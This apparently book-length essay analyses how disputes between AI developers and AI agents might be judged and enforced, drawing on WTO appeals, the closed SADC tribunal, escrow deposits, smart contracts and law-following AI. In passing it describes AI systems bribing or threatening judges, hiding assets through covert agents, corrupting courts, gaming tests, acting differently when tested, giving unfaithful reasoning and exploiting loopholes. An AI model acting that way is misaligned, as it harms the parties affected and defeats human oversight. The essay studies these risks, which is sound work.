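| Judges on the panel | Errors if independent | Errors if identical | Errors if alike in half of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 20% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 20% | 12.9% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 20% | 11.0% |

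In the last column, adding judges never brings the error rate below 10 per cent. Real models seem to share many of their mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers. A panel of the three best models may therefore be less useful than one that includes a weaker model, or a person, whose mistakes are different.

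Independence also affects deterrence. If a judge wrongly clears 20 per cent of cheats and wrongly condemns 20 per cent of honest traders who face a complaint, the penalty needed in the base example rises from 6 to 6/0.6 = 10. Three independent judges voting by majority bring it down to 6/0.792, or about 7.6, while three copies of the same judge leave it at 10.

Copies are also easier to manipulate. An argument that misleads one will mislead the others, and a party with access to the same model can find out beforehand how it responds. The World Trade Organization's appeals body drew three of its seven members at random for each case. A tribunal could draw its judges at random from a pool of different models after both sides had submitted their arguments, so neither could prepare for a particular judge.

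### Who could supply a judge that no party built?

Harrow and Castell could probably find a suitable model, since neither company develops AI. They would need to check that the judge's developer did not also supply one side's agent or have one side as a major customer. They could then test the model in a way that is impossible with people, by giving it several hundred invented disputes, erasing its memory, and running the same disputes again with the companies' names exchanged. They would reject the model if its verdicts depended on the names. The test would catch a simple bias, but not one that a developer had trained the model to show only in rare circumstances.

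Two leading developers would have more trouble finding a neutral AI judge, because almost every capable model comes from one of them or from a competitor that may gain from the ruling. If they choose a model with open weights, both sides can run it themselves and confirm that nobody has changed it since they agreed on it. But its developer chose how to train it, and nobody can yet tell from the weights whether it favors anyone. A university or an international body could train its own model, but it would probably be weaker than the systems it had to judge, and they might mislead it with arguments whose flaws it could not detect.

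When the parties are AI systems acting for themselves, humans may be the only judges that none of the parties built. But people are slow, and a capable system could flatter, bribe or threaten them. One compromise is to let each side supply an AI judge and give the deciding vote to human judges whom both sides accept. The AI judges would probably favour the sides that chose them, as national judges do in The Hague, but each would also have reason to point out errors in the other's argument. The human judges would still have to tell which criticisms were right, which becomes harder the more the systems on either side surpass them in ability.

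## How appeals work, and how member states shut courts down

In an *appeal*, a second body reviews a decision and changes it if it is wrong. A party needs this when it has lost because the judges made a mistake or took a bribe. But the second body is also another target for states that dislike the court. In 2019 the United States halted the appeals court of the World Trade Organization (WTO) by refusing to let other members fill its empty seats. In southern Africa, heads of state closed an entire tribunal after it ruled against one of their governments.

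### What an appeal adds and what it costs

The most obvious use of an appeal is to correct errors. Chinese courts had been ordering patent holders not to pursue related lawsuits in other countries, and the European Union complained to the WTO. The first panel rejected the EU's main claims. JD Supra's *EU v China* explains that on appeal in July 2025, arbitrators reversed key parts of the panel's reasoning and held that the Chinese policy broke the WTO's rules on patents.

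Appeals also keep rules consistent. After Argentina's economy collapsed in 2001, two American energy companies, CMS and LG&E, brought arbitration claims against it under the same treaty and over the same emergency measures. One tribunal rejected Argentina's defence that it had acted out of necessity and awarded CMS $133 million, while the other accepted that defence for about 17 months of the crisis. No higher court could decide which tribunal was right, so investors could not tell how the next one would rule.

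An appeal can also reverse a captured panel's ruling, as long as whoever captured the panel has no influence over the appeal judges. If the judges are AI models, the appeal should go to people or to a different model, not to a copy of the first judge.

Appeals also cause delay, which can cancel the benefit of greater accuracy. In the law merchant example, a tribunal that wrongly clears one cheat in five needs a penalty of 7.5 to deter cheating, provided that nobody makes baseless complaints. An appeal that halves the error rate lowers the required penalty to about 6.7. But a penalty deters less if the loser pays it only after the appeal. With δ at 0.99, an appeal that takes 12 rounds raises the required penalty back above 7.5.

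The other drawback is that a party that wants to influence every case would have to reach only a handful of appeal judges, instead of dozens of panels.

### Annulment, a much narrower review

Awards to foreign investors usually get less review than this. Many of them fall under the ICSID Convention, a 1965 treaty that set up an arbitration centre at the World Bank. The loser can ask a three-person committee to *annul* the award, which means cancelling it without replacing it. The convention allows this only if the tribunal was improperly formed, clearly exceeded its powers, had a corrupt member, seriously departed from a basic rule of procedure, or gave no reasons. A mistake about the law or the facts is not enough. In the CMS case, the committee found in 2007 that the arbitrators had made plain errors of law about necessity, but it had no power to correct them, so it left the damages in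 place.

Annulment would probably be enough for Harrow and Castell. They want to end their dispute quickly, and few other firms will care how an arbitrator reads their contract. A full appeal would be more useful to AI developers who had agreed on common safety tests, because a wrong reading of "adequate test" could affect every later case.

### How a trade ruling takes effect

The WTO's rules, in force since 1995, provide for a full appeal on questions of law. A dispute goes through six stages.

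1. **Talks.** The complaining state must first try to negotiate, usually for 60 days.
2. **Panel.** It can then ask for a panel. The other side can block the first request but not the second.
3. **Adoption.** Within 60 days of its circulation, the panel's report becomes binding unless a party appeals or every member agrees to reject it.
4. **Appeal.** Three of the Appellate Body's seven judges review the panel's legal findings and uphold, change or reverse them.
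5. **Final adoption.** Their report becomes binding within 30 days unless every member agrees to reject it.
6. **Compliance.** If the loser still does not comply, the winner can get permission to raise tariffs on it.

Adoption is almost automatic, because the winner would have to join in rejecting its own victory. Lawyers call this *reverse consensus*.

Members appoint Appellate Body judges by ordinary consensus, for four years with a possible second term. The 1995 reform ended the losing side's veto over rulings, but any member can still block an appointment with one formal objection.

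### What the United States objected to

*Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, by Japan's trade ministry (METI), sets out eight American complaints about the body's judges. The United States said that they missed the 90-day deadline for deciding appeals, kept hearing cases after their terms had ended, answered questions that the dispute did not raise, second-guessed the meaning of members' domestic laws, and expected panels to treat their reports as precedent. In 2020 it added that they failed to make required recommendations when a disputed measure had expired, and that they took up matters reserved for other WTO bodies and for the members themselves.

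Much of the anger behind these complaints came from two lines of rulings. The first concerned *zeroing*, a way of calculating whether a foreign firm is dumping goods, or selling them abroad for less than at home. Suppose a firm sells half its exports to the United States at $10 below the home price and half at $10 above it. On average there is no dumping. But an official who counts the higher-priced half as zero instead of minus $10 finds average dumping of $5 and can impose a duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing. The second concerned subsidies. The Appellate Body held that state ownership alone does not make a company a "public body" whose support counts as a subsidy. In the American view, this let China subsidise its industries through state-owned firms.

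Some of the procedural complaints were fair. The treaty limits appeals to 90 days, and many took longer. The judges themselves had written the rule that let departing colleagues finish their cases. The complaint about precedent is weaker, since consistent rules are one of the main reasons to have an appeals court. IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* finds that panels still treat the old appeal rulings as implicitly authoritative, even though no appeals court now exists to overturn a panel that ignores them.

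Other members offered to meet most of the objections. In 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drew up a proposal covering the deadline, departing judges, unnecessary opinions, precedent and overreach. According to METI, a great majority supported it. The United States refused because nobody had discussed why the Appellate Body had departed from the rules or how to make sure it would follow them in future. That is a serious question about any court that interprets the limits on its own powers, but no draft text could fully answer it, so a state that insists on an answer can go on blocking indefinitely.

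### An appeals court with no judges

The United States had opposed the reappointment of individual judges under President Obama. Under President Trump it began to block every appointment, and from June 2017 judges left without being replaced. On 11 December 2019 only Hong Zhao of China remained, and an appeal needs three judges. Sacerdoti (2021), in *The WTO in 2019*, counts ten appeals left pending that day. Zhao's term ended in 2020, and President Biden's administration continued to block appointments.

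Because the WTO's appeals court has no judges, a state that loses before a panel can block the ruling by appealing. Under the WTO's rules, members cannot adopt a panel report until any appeal against it is complete, so a ruling whose appeal is never heard never becomes binding. Trade lawyers call this *appealing into the void*. The equivalent in the law merchant model would be a trader keeping a judgment off the public register forever by appealing to a court with no judges.

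METI counts 26 such appeals by the end of March 2025. The parties later settled two of the disputes. The other 24, together with seven appeals filed before the court stopped working, were still suspended.

The United States has itself appealed a ruling to the court that it keeps empty. On 30 January 2026 a panel ruled for China against American tax credits that rewarded companies for using domestic content. Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reports that on 24 February the United States blocked appointments to the court for the 95th time and appealed the ruling at the same meeting. Naidu (2026), in *Into the Void*, concludes that countries demanding new limits on others' subsidies have shown they can keep prohibited subsidies of their own without meaningful consequence.

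Supporters of the court also appeal into the void. In November 2025 both the EU and Indonesia did so over European duties on Indonesian steel, after the EU had repeatedly asked Indonesia to accept a substitute form of appeal. A state that stops appealing into the void while its opponents continue will obey the rulings it loses and gain little from those it wins. The EU changed its law in 2021 so that it could retaliate against a state that blocks a ruling this way, and Brazil did the same in 2022. They would be retaliating without a final decision from a neutral judge, which is the situation the court was meant to replace.

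### What happened to the caseload

METI compares the five years before the court stopped working with the five years after.

| | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for talks, the first step in a dispute | 105 | 38 |
| Disputes in which members set up a panel | 77 | 27 |
| Disputes with an adopted panel report | 44 | 13 |
| Disputes settled, withdrawn or dropped | 11 | 20 |

The earlier period includes a burst of complaints about the tariffs of President Trump's first term, so the comparison may exaggerate the fall. UNCTAD's *Global Trade Update (March 2026)* (2026), from the UN's trade and development body, uses a longer baseline and finds a similar drop. New disputes averaged 19 a year from 2010 to 2019 and 8.5 a year from 2020 to 2025. Together, the two sets of figures imply about 17 a year in 2010–2014, before those tariffs, which is still twice the recent rate. The pandemic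 may explain part of the drop in 2020 and 2021, but it explains little of the low numbers since then.

The rise in settlements is harder to interpret. Some winners may have settled for less than the panel gave them because the loser could otherwise have blocked the ruling by appealing "into the void". *Appeals After the Appellate Body* describes a dispute over Thai cigarette duties in which the two sides brought in a facilitator to help them settle.

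States still file complaints at the WTO. MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026) reports 13 new disputes in 2025, up from 10 in 2024. Six of the complaints concerned the Trump administration's tariffs, according to *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026). The governments that filed those six knew that the United States could block any ruling against it by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. They presumably thought that a public finding by a panel, or the bargaining that comes before one, was worth the legal fees.

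### The substitute that other members built

In April 2020 the EU and a group of other members set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, or MPIA. Its members promise not to appeal to the empty court in disputes with one another. They take any appeal to arbitrators instead, using a clause in the WTO's rules that allows arbitration by agreement. METI calls the arrangement a gentlemen's agreement, because the two sides still have to sign a separate arbitration agreement for each dispute.

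The arrangement's membership has grown steadily, reaching 62 WTO members that cover 60.4 per cent of world trade when Cambodia joined in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). Its appeal arbitrators are drawn at random from a pool of ten. China, Japan, Britain and Brazil belong. The United States, India and Indonesia were not among the participants that signed the March 2026 ministers' statement, *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System*. The arrangement works only when both sides of a dispute belong to it. If members trade with each other and with non-members in proportion to their shares of world trade, only about 36 per cent of that trade is between two members.

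By the end of March 2025, the parties to 13 disputes had agreed to use the MPIA or a procedure modelled on it. Five of these disputes had ended in settlement or withdrawal, four had ended with members adopting the panel's report without an appeal, and two were still before panels. Only two had gone to appeal, one between the EU and Colombia over frozen fries and one between the EU and Turkey over medicines. The Chinese patent case later became the third. The four unappealed reports are mildly encouraging, since states that lose a case have some reason to appeal if they think they could win. But the governments that join the MPIA are those already inclined to accept rulings, so their conduct is weak evidence of how the United States would behave under the same rules.

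The substitute also responds to some of the American criticisms. Wolters Kluwer's *Three Years of the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement* notes that Turkey, which was not a member, borrowed several MPIA terms for its one-off arbitration with the EU. The arbitrators would address only the issues necessary to settle the dispute and could streamline the proceedings, and both sides promised to obey the award.

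### Where the WTO stood in late 2026

Appointments to the Appellate Body were still blocked on 24 November 2026. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), a summary of that day's meeting, reports that Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, introduced a proposal to fill the vacancies for the 102nd time, and the United States again refused. The United States cited 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 in which, it said, the Appellate Body had created new rights and obligations. It also rejected the argument that the court should work normally while members discuss reform. Colombia replied that the rules oblige members to fill vacancies as they arise, even during reform talks.

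At the same meeting Brazil asked for a panel on American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent, and the United States objected. Brazil can ask again and will then get its panel. If Brazil wins, the United States can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. China and Turkey, still looking for a settlement, asked for more time before members considered a panel report, circulated in July, on Turkey's treatment of Chinese electric vehicles.

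Members have begun to discuss making panel reports final, which would end appeals into the void by doing without an appeals court. In the working paper *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement* (2025), Sumana and Van den Bossche, one of whom is a former member of the Appellate Body, expect the court to stay shut for years. In June 2026 the EU said that work on reform should resume "when the conditions are ripe" (EEAS, *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026*, 2026).

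### The tribunal that southern African leaders closed

The Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc, opened a tribunal in Windhoek, Namibia, in 2005. Unlike the WTO's court, it let private people sue governments once they had tried every legal remedy at home.

Zimbabwe was then taking farmland from white owners, and a 2005 amendment to its constitution barred its courts from hearing their challenges. Mike Campbell, a farmer, went to the regional tribunal in 2007, and 77 others joined the case. In November 2008 the judges held that Zimbabwe had denied the farmers access to justice and discriminated against them by race. They ordered Zimbabwe not to disturb the farmers still on their land and to compensate three who had already lost theirs.

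Zimbabwe refused to comply and denied that the tribunal had any authority over it. The judges could only report the refusal to the bloc's summit of heads of state, which decides by consensus and included Zimbabwe's president. In August 2010 the leaders ordered a review of the tribunal's role and did not reappoint the judges whose terms were ending. The review found that the tribunal had a sound legal basis. In May 2011 the leaders nevertheless barred it from hearing any cases and let the remaining judges' terms run out. In 2014 they signed a protocol for a new tribunal that would hear only disputes between states.

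The farmers got a little help from South African courts, which enforced an order for legal costs against a house that Zimbabwe owned in Cape Town. In 2018 South Africa's Constitutional Court held that the country's president had acted unlawfully by joining the decision to suspend the tribunal and by signing the new protocol. By then the tribunal had been shut for more than seven years, and the judgment did not reopen it.

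One powerful member left the WTO's Appellate Body without judges by blocking appointments, against the wishes of almost every other member. The WTO's panels carried on, and the other members could build a substitute for appeals among themselves. The Windhoek tribunal was shut down by its member states acting together. Most of them had done nothing to the Zimbabwean farmers, but each could imagine its own citizens bringing the next case. They removed the only court and the right of private people to sue, so no willing group of states was left to build a replacement. A rule against vetoes might have saved the Appellate Body, but it would not have helped the Windhoek tribunal.

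### Why a veto is likely to be used

Suppose six AI developers set up a court and appoint its judges by consensus. Each has a 5 per cent chance in any year of wanting to block an appointment, perhaps because it has just lost a case, and these chances are independent. The probability that nobody wants to block in a given year is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. For ten years in a row it is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046,

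which is less than 5 per cent. On average the first block comes in the fourth year. To have even odds of ten quiet years, each developer's yearly chance would have to be below about 1.2 per cent.

That estimate depends on the six member states deciding independently. If all six wanted to block in the same years, the chance of ten years without a block would be 0.95¹⁰, or 60 per cent, but none of the six would support the court in the years when they did block. A block must also last long enough to empty the court. With seven judges on evenly staggered four-year terms, a seat falls vacant about every seven months, and a court that needs three judges stops working at the fifth vacancy, some 27 months after the first. The Appellate Body took about two and a half years to reach that point. Staggered terms therefore protect a court from a brief block, but not from a policy that three American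 administrations in a row have followed.

Requiring more members to join a block helps far more than one might guess.

| Votes needed to appoint a judge | Members needed to block | Chance of ten years without a block |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 of 6 | 2 | 72% |
| 4 of 6 | 3 | 98% |

### Ways to keep the seats filled

A candidate for the International Court of Justice needs an absolute majority in both the General Assembly and the Security Council, whose permanent members have no veto in these elections. In 2017 Britain withdrew its candidate because the candidate lacked enough support in the Assembly. The Court had no British judge for the first time, but Britain stayed under its jurisdiction.

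A leading AI developer might be less patient. If five smaller rivals could outvote it on every appointment, it would have good reason to expect hostile judges and to leave. Giving it votes in proportion to its size would bring back the veto. Requiring five votes out of six is a plausible compromise, because any member, including the leader, would then need one ally to block an appointment. Voting works much less well for AI systems acting for themselves, because a system that can copy itself could multiply its votes unless the court first decided which copies count as one member.

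*Default appointments* avoid the vote. If members have not filled a seat within, say, 90 days, an outsider fills it, much as the WTO's Director-General can name a panel when the two sides cannot agree. Developers would have to choose an outsider before any dispute arises, and it would have to be someone who does not depend on them for money or computing power. That rules out many of the universities and institutes that know most about AI. Filling seats by random draw from a pool approved in advance requires less trust in any one person, but members must agree again when the pool runs low.

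Another default rule keeps judges in office until they are replaced, as the statute of the International Court of Justice provides. A member that dislikes the current judges then gains nothing by blocking their successors, but a member that likes them gains a lot, so the rule needs a time limit. AI judges would not retire or die, and several custodians could each hold a copy of the model so that no single member could withdraw it. But a model that was as capable as the parties when they chose it may be far less capable than they are two years later. Members could then make the court ineffective by never agreeing on an upgrade.

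*Fallback panels* remove a losing state's reason for blocking the appeals court. Suppose a panel's ruling would leave the loser 6 units worse off, and a working appeals court would overturn one ruling in five. The loser's expected loss is then 4.8. If an appeal suspends the ruling and the appeals court is empty, the loser gives up nothing, so an empty court saves it 4.8 in every case it loses. If the founding agreement instead makes the panel's ruling final whenever nobody can hear an appeal within a fixed time, an empty court leaves the loser with the full loss of 6, which is 1.2 more than it would expect with a working court. States that win often would now gain 1.2 from keeping the court empty in each case they win, but that is a much smaller incentive than 4.8.

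This looks like the best single protection for a court whose members are AI developers. It requires only a clause that all of them accept before they know who will lose, with no trusted appointer or later vote. Its weakness is that it leaves every decision to the panels, so members must also be unable to block a panel from forming. It also doesn't help against a loser strong enough to ignore a final ruling.

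None of these rules would stop the developers from closing the court together, as the southern African leaders did. They might all want to after a ruling in favour of a user, an employee or the public, because each could be the next defendant. The people the court protects would need a say in whether it survives. National laws could license only developers that belong to the court, and customers' contracts could name it as the place to settle disputes. A notice period of a year or two, with a guarantee that cases already filed go on to judgment, would at least let someone in Mike Campbell's position finish their case.

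## Rulings that carry themselves out

A founding agreement can make a ruling final, but a strong enough loser can still ignore it. The parties may be able to deal with this in advance by setting up a mechanism that carries out the ruling without needing the loser's consent again. This makes the ruling *self-executing*. The mechanism might be a deposit held by an outsider, a program that moves money, or an AI agent built to obey an agreement.

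### How large a deposit must be

Suppose Castell leaves a deposit of B with a bank that neither company controls, and the bank must pay it to Harrow if an arbitrator finds that Castell cheated. Castell would gain g by cheating. As before, the arbitrator clears a cheat with probability μ and condemns an honest party with probability ε.

Cheating then brings Castell g − (1 − μ)B on average, and honesty costs it εB if Harrow complains anyway. As with the law merchant's penalties, honesty pays at least as well if

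(1 − μ − ε)B ≥ g.

With g at 10, μ at 0.2 and ε at 0.1, the deposit must be at least 10/0.7, or about 14.3.

| Cheats wrongly cleared (μ) | Honest parties wrongly condemned (ε) | Deposit needed if g = 10 | Average loss to an honest party facing a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 14.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No deposit is enough | – |

The discount factor δ does not appear in this condition, because the loser no longer decides whether to pay. A trader that plans to leave the market tomorrow would ignore the law merchant's judgment, but it would still lose its deposit.

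Honest parties must still be willing to make the deposit. If baseless complaints are common, a large deposit can drive them out of the market, as the law merchant's larger penalties can.

A powerful party may also be able to take its deposit back. If it can recover the money with probability s, by force, hacking or pressure on the bank, the condition becomes (1 − s)(1 − μ − ε)B ≥ g. A 50% chance of recovery doubles the necessary deposit to 28.6. If recovery is certain, no deposit deters anything. A state's deposit in its own central bank is therefore worthless as security, and an AI system that is very good at hacking might be able to empty almost any account.

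The largest deposit a party can afford may also be too small to deter cheating. With the same error rates, a party that deposits everything it owns, say 100, still has reason to cheat for any gain above 70. A developer might value a decisive lead over its rivals at more than all its present wealth. If it expects to control much of the economy afterwards, it may hardly care about losing the deposit.

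### An account that ran low

The Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal, which paid American claimants from Iranian money held abroad, shows another weakness of deposits. Iran had promised to keep at least $500 million in the account until it had paid every award against it, but in November 1992 it stopped refilling the account. The United States asked the tribunal to order Iran to restore the balance, and later brought a second case there about the same shortfall.

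American claimants still received more than $2.5 billion through the tribunal, according to a State Department statement quoted by The Jewish Press. But only Iran could decide to refill the account. A deposit that must cover many disputes should therefore be large enough from the start, or the agreement should automatically suspend some benefit when the balance falls.

### When software can decide

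A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and release it when certain conditions are met. *The Agent Economy* (2026) claims that such a program serves as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court system. In its example, one agent hires another to perform a computation and deposits the payment. The second agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work, and the program checks the proof and pays.

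That works because a program can check the proof, but it can less easily check whether a market report is any good. Virtuals Protocol's ACP, a system through which AI agents hire one another, therefore allows for an evaluator. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), ACP puts the client's money into an escrow contract that records the client, the provider, any evaluator, and an expiry date. The contract pays the provider, minus fees, if the job succeeds, and refunds the client if it fails or the time runs out.

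The evaluator acts as a judge, and a provider can try to corrupt it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, warns that a provider might bribe the evaluator, secretly own it, or fill the pool with evaluators it controls. One of the survey's remedies is to make evaluators post deposits that they lose for misconduct, but then somebody has to decide whether an evaluator misbehaved. The scheme in *Quantifying Trust* (2026) also relies on an evaluator's judgment. An agent locks up collateral before a job and may lose it if the evaluator confirms, for example, an unauthorised transfer.

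*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* limits automatic payment to losses that a formula can calculate. Suppose an agent might delete too much of a customer's database. Before the agent starts, its operator locks up a $10,000 bond and registers a contract that specifies which part of the database the agent may touch, how to restore it from a backup, and how much to pay for lost rows and downtime, up to $1,000. If something goes wrong, the system restores what it can, then calculates the payment for the rest. It releases the money unless somebody stakes a deposit to challenge the claim. Covered claims that are disputed or need judgement go to arbitrators.

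In simulations, this cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with a system that only checked permissions and made local repairs. An ordinary company that held the deposits and applied the same payment rule reduced it by exactly as much, so the blockchain changed only whom the parties had to trust.

The system also depends on outsiders checking claims. When nobody challenged inflated claims, uncompensated losses in the simulation rose about fivefold. If both sides stake the same amount and checking costs almost nothing, a challenge is worthwhile only when the claim is more likely to be false than true. For small claims, even a modest checking cost may make a challenge not worthwhile. The bond can also run out. It covers ten claims of the maximum size, and 16 simultaneous failures exhausted it. Agents that run on the same model could easily fail together.

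The protocol excludes leaked data, irreversible transfers and damage to reputation, because nobody can put a reliable limit on the loss beforehand. Much of the dispute between Harrow and Castell would therefore fall outside it. A program could pay Harrow two million dollars from Castell's deposit once an arbitrator had set the amount, but it could not work out what the misuse of the records had cost or make sure Harrow had deleted every copy of the claims data.

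### Agents that refuse to break the law

A deposit makes a breach expensive, whereas a law-following AI agent would refuse to commit one. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes agents that are loyal to their principals but will not break the law for them. An earlier series of essays, beginning with *Law-Following AI 1*, sets out the same idea, with agents that would interpret laws as a lawyer does.

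According to the series, such agents would protect both agreements and the courts that hear disputes about them. For example, two leading developers might agree to share their profits and adopt common safety measures so that neither feels forced to race. Each may still fear that the other will build an AI system that is loyal to its developer but willing to break the law. That system could create a hidden agent to earn money and send it directly to shareholders, leaving the company with little for a court to seize. It could also corrupt the court.

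Under the series' proposal, both developers would use only law-following agents above a certain level of ability, with a neutral inspector, bound by confidentiality, checking the agents. The developers would instruct the agents to treat the agreement as binding on them. In a dispute, each side could use only AI systems that were also available to the other. These terms would keep the loser's assets within a court's reach and stop either side from overwhelming the judge with better AI lawyers, though the arrangement would still have gaps, according to the series.

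The case for law-following AI agents is strongest in government, because governments are hard to sue and can pardon their own officials. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that few workshop participants disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human staff. An official who receives an illegal order may fear prison or disgrace, but an AI agent would have no such fear by default.

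An agent can also obey the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) discusses how an AI system told to make as much profit as it legally can might find loopholes too complicated for people to notice. Researchers do not yet know whether they can build agents that treat the law as a duty rather than look for ways around it. Tests may not answer this question, because AI agents often find ways to pass a test without doing what it was meant to measure.

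### Treaty-following AI

*Treaty-Following AI* (2025) extends the idea to agreements between states. A state's AI agents would follow its instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. Suppose two states promise not to use AI agents to attack each other's power grids, and an official orders an agent to prepare such an attack. Before acting, the agent would go through five steps.

1. **Spot the problem.** It checks whether the order, or any step in its own plan, might conflict with the treaty.
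2. **Read the provision.** It finds the relevant clause and considers its plausible meanings.
3. **Look further.** If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of a tribunal named in the treaty.
4. **Estimate the risk.** It judges how likely the action is to be a breach and compares this with the legal risk that the treaty allows.
5. **Decide.** It goes ahead, refuses, or suggests a lawful alternative.

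A full analysis before every action would be slow and expensive. The article suggests that agents could rely on quick judgement in routine cases, much as people call a lawyer only when they are unsure.

If this worked, it could help with the problem of shifting power. In the earlier example, a rising side promised to accept $200 but would later be strong enough to demand $260. The promise would be believable if the rising side couldn't take the extra $60 without its agents and the agents would refuse to help. The article suggests that a leading state could make an almost irrevocable promise to share the benefits of AI with states that had fallen behind. Treaty-following agents might also reduce the need for intrusive inspections, and a government could no longer let its agents break a treaty and then deny having ordered it.

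These benefits depend on which agents the treaty covers. If it binds only the army's agents, the government can give the prohibited job to another department. The benefits depend just as much on the terms of withdrawal, because the promise would mean little if a state could leave the treaty, and release its agents from it, on a day's notice.

### Who interprets the treaty

The agents could apply the usual rules for reading treaties, set out in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. An interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and also considers how the parties have applied the treaty since. A state could exploit this by flooding the internet with false evidence of how the treaty has been applied. The article cites the Pravda network, a group of websites and accounts that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles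 a day. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives at least 33 per cent of the time.

Agents may also favour their own side. Government lawyers often choose a defensible reading that suits their government, and states may want their agents to do the same. The agents of two rival states could then obey the same treaty in different ways, and each state would think the other was cheating.

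The article's other option is for states to write special rules of interpretation into the treaty and set up an arbitral body or court with authority to settle its meaning. The judges would rule on real incidents and could also decide hypothetical cases, so that agents had guidance before a crisis. Agents would follow these rulings and might eventually extrapolate from them. Human judges would make the final decisions, which makes it less likely that agents will reach a bizarre legal conclusion and act on it. The article acknowledges that a tribunal could stray so far from what the member states want that they leave the treaty.

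The article also calls today's agents too unreliable for the scheme. An agent's written reasoning may not show how it reached its decision. In one experiment the article describes, AI models correctly explained how to identify customary international law, but had done a general literature search instead. An agent might adopt a strained reading to please its principal, or follow the treaty only when it recognised a test. Several agents working together could break the law through actions that are each lawful on their own.

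Verification may be the hardest obstacle. Each state would have to know that the other's agents followed the treaty and that their successors would too. Inspectors could compare the models in use with approved copies, or agents could connect regularly to a certified server that audited their legal decisions. Neither method would reveal an agent running in a secret data centre. According to the article, large data centres are hard to hide, but that helps only if a small one could not do serious damage.

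### Why a binding agreement still needs a judge

Parties that could bind themselves this firmly might seem to have no use for a judge. But nobody can write an agreement that covers every situation. In the treaty on power grids, for example, it may be unclear whether a private power station that serves only a military data centre is part of the grid. Suppose the text settles 999 out of every 1,000 new situations, and the agents meet 1,000 of them a year. The chance of at least one that it does not settle is

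1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Even a very thorough treaty would probably show gaps in its first year. AI systems could draft longer agreements than people can, but they would also create situations nobody had foreseen.

The parties could negotiate again whenever they found a gap, but the side that benefits from the gap has reason to refuse, and it may have become stronger since the original deal. They could toss a coin, but that would encourage baseless claims. One proposal in the essays on law-following AI is to resolve any ambiguity in favour of tighter limits on agents. This would settle many gaps with little effort, but it could also forbid things that both sides want, and the agents might disagree about whether a clause was ambiguous. The parties could also build an AI system together to fill the gaps, but that system would be a judge.

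Self-binding agents can therefore remove the need to enforce rulings, but somebody still has to make the rulings. A tribunal might hear few cases, because agents that can predict how it would rule can act on the prediction without bringing a case. Participants at the 2025 workshop discussed designing law-following agents to do this.

### A larger prize for capture

Automatic execution of rulings makes capturing the judge more valuable. Suppose a favourable reading of a treaty is worth $1 million to one side in each of 200 disputes. Control of the judge is then worth $120 million to that side if losers obey 60 per cent of rulings, and $200 million if agents carry out every ruling.

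The loser also gives up its power to refuse a corruptly obtained ruling. Nigeria had not yet paid P&ID's multibillion-dollar award when it uncovered the fraud, so it could ask a court to set the award aside before paying. If software had paid the award from a deposit in 2017, Nigeria would have had to recover the money from a company with a strong reason to hide it.

Honest rulings can do damage on this scale too. People tolerate some strict rules because officials rarely enforce them. The workshop's proceedings give the example of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, where automated monitoring could give rarely enforced rules effects that legislators never intended. A judge who interprets a rule for millions of agents may not discover the interpretation's effects until all of them have followed it.

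A delay before each ruling takes effect would give the loser time to appeal or investigate, but it would also give a powerful loser time to replace its agents. The parties could instead require two separate tribunals to agree before a new interpretation binds anyone. If a party had a 10 per cent chance of corrupting each tribunal, and the chances were independent, it would have a 1 per cent chance of corrupting both. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument for spreading the oversight of AI among many centres. If the tribunals disagreed, agents would have no answer, so the treaty would also need a default, such as keeping the old interpretation until both tribunals accept a new one.

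### Could AI systems make deals that people cannot?

In the most ambitious version of self-binding, AI systems would negotiate an end to military competition. Rival states could all gain by spending less on weapons, but a state that disarms first risks attack. If the rivals gave control of their weapons to an AI system that reliably followed agreed rules, none of them could break the deal later. AI systems might set this up because, unlike governments, they could inspect one another's weights, place them in joint custody, or train a successor together.

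Two sides with completely opposed goals can still reach a bargain. In the earlier example of a war that one side had a 90 per cent chance of winning, a lottery for the whole prize could give both sides the same odds as the war, without destroying a fifth of the prize. The exception is a party that values the other's losses for their own sake. Leaders could accept a deal without completely trusting the AI systems, as long as they preferred it to war or to falling hopelessly behind. If a few agreements held, they could lead to broader ones.

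The plan is weakest on verification. Inspecting a model's weights reveals little, so one side could sabotage the jointly trained successor without being caught, and any tool for detecting sabotage would also need checking. The parties may not need certainty if the alternative is bad enough, but a party that wrongly gives up its weapons may have no chance to correct the mistake. Both sides would also have to hand over their weapons before the lottery, or the loser could refuse the result.

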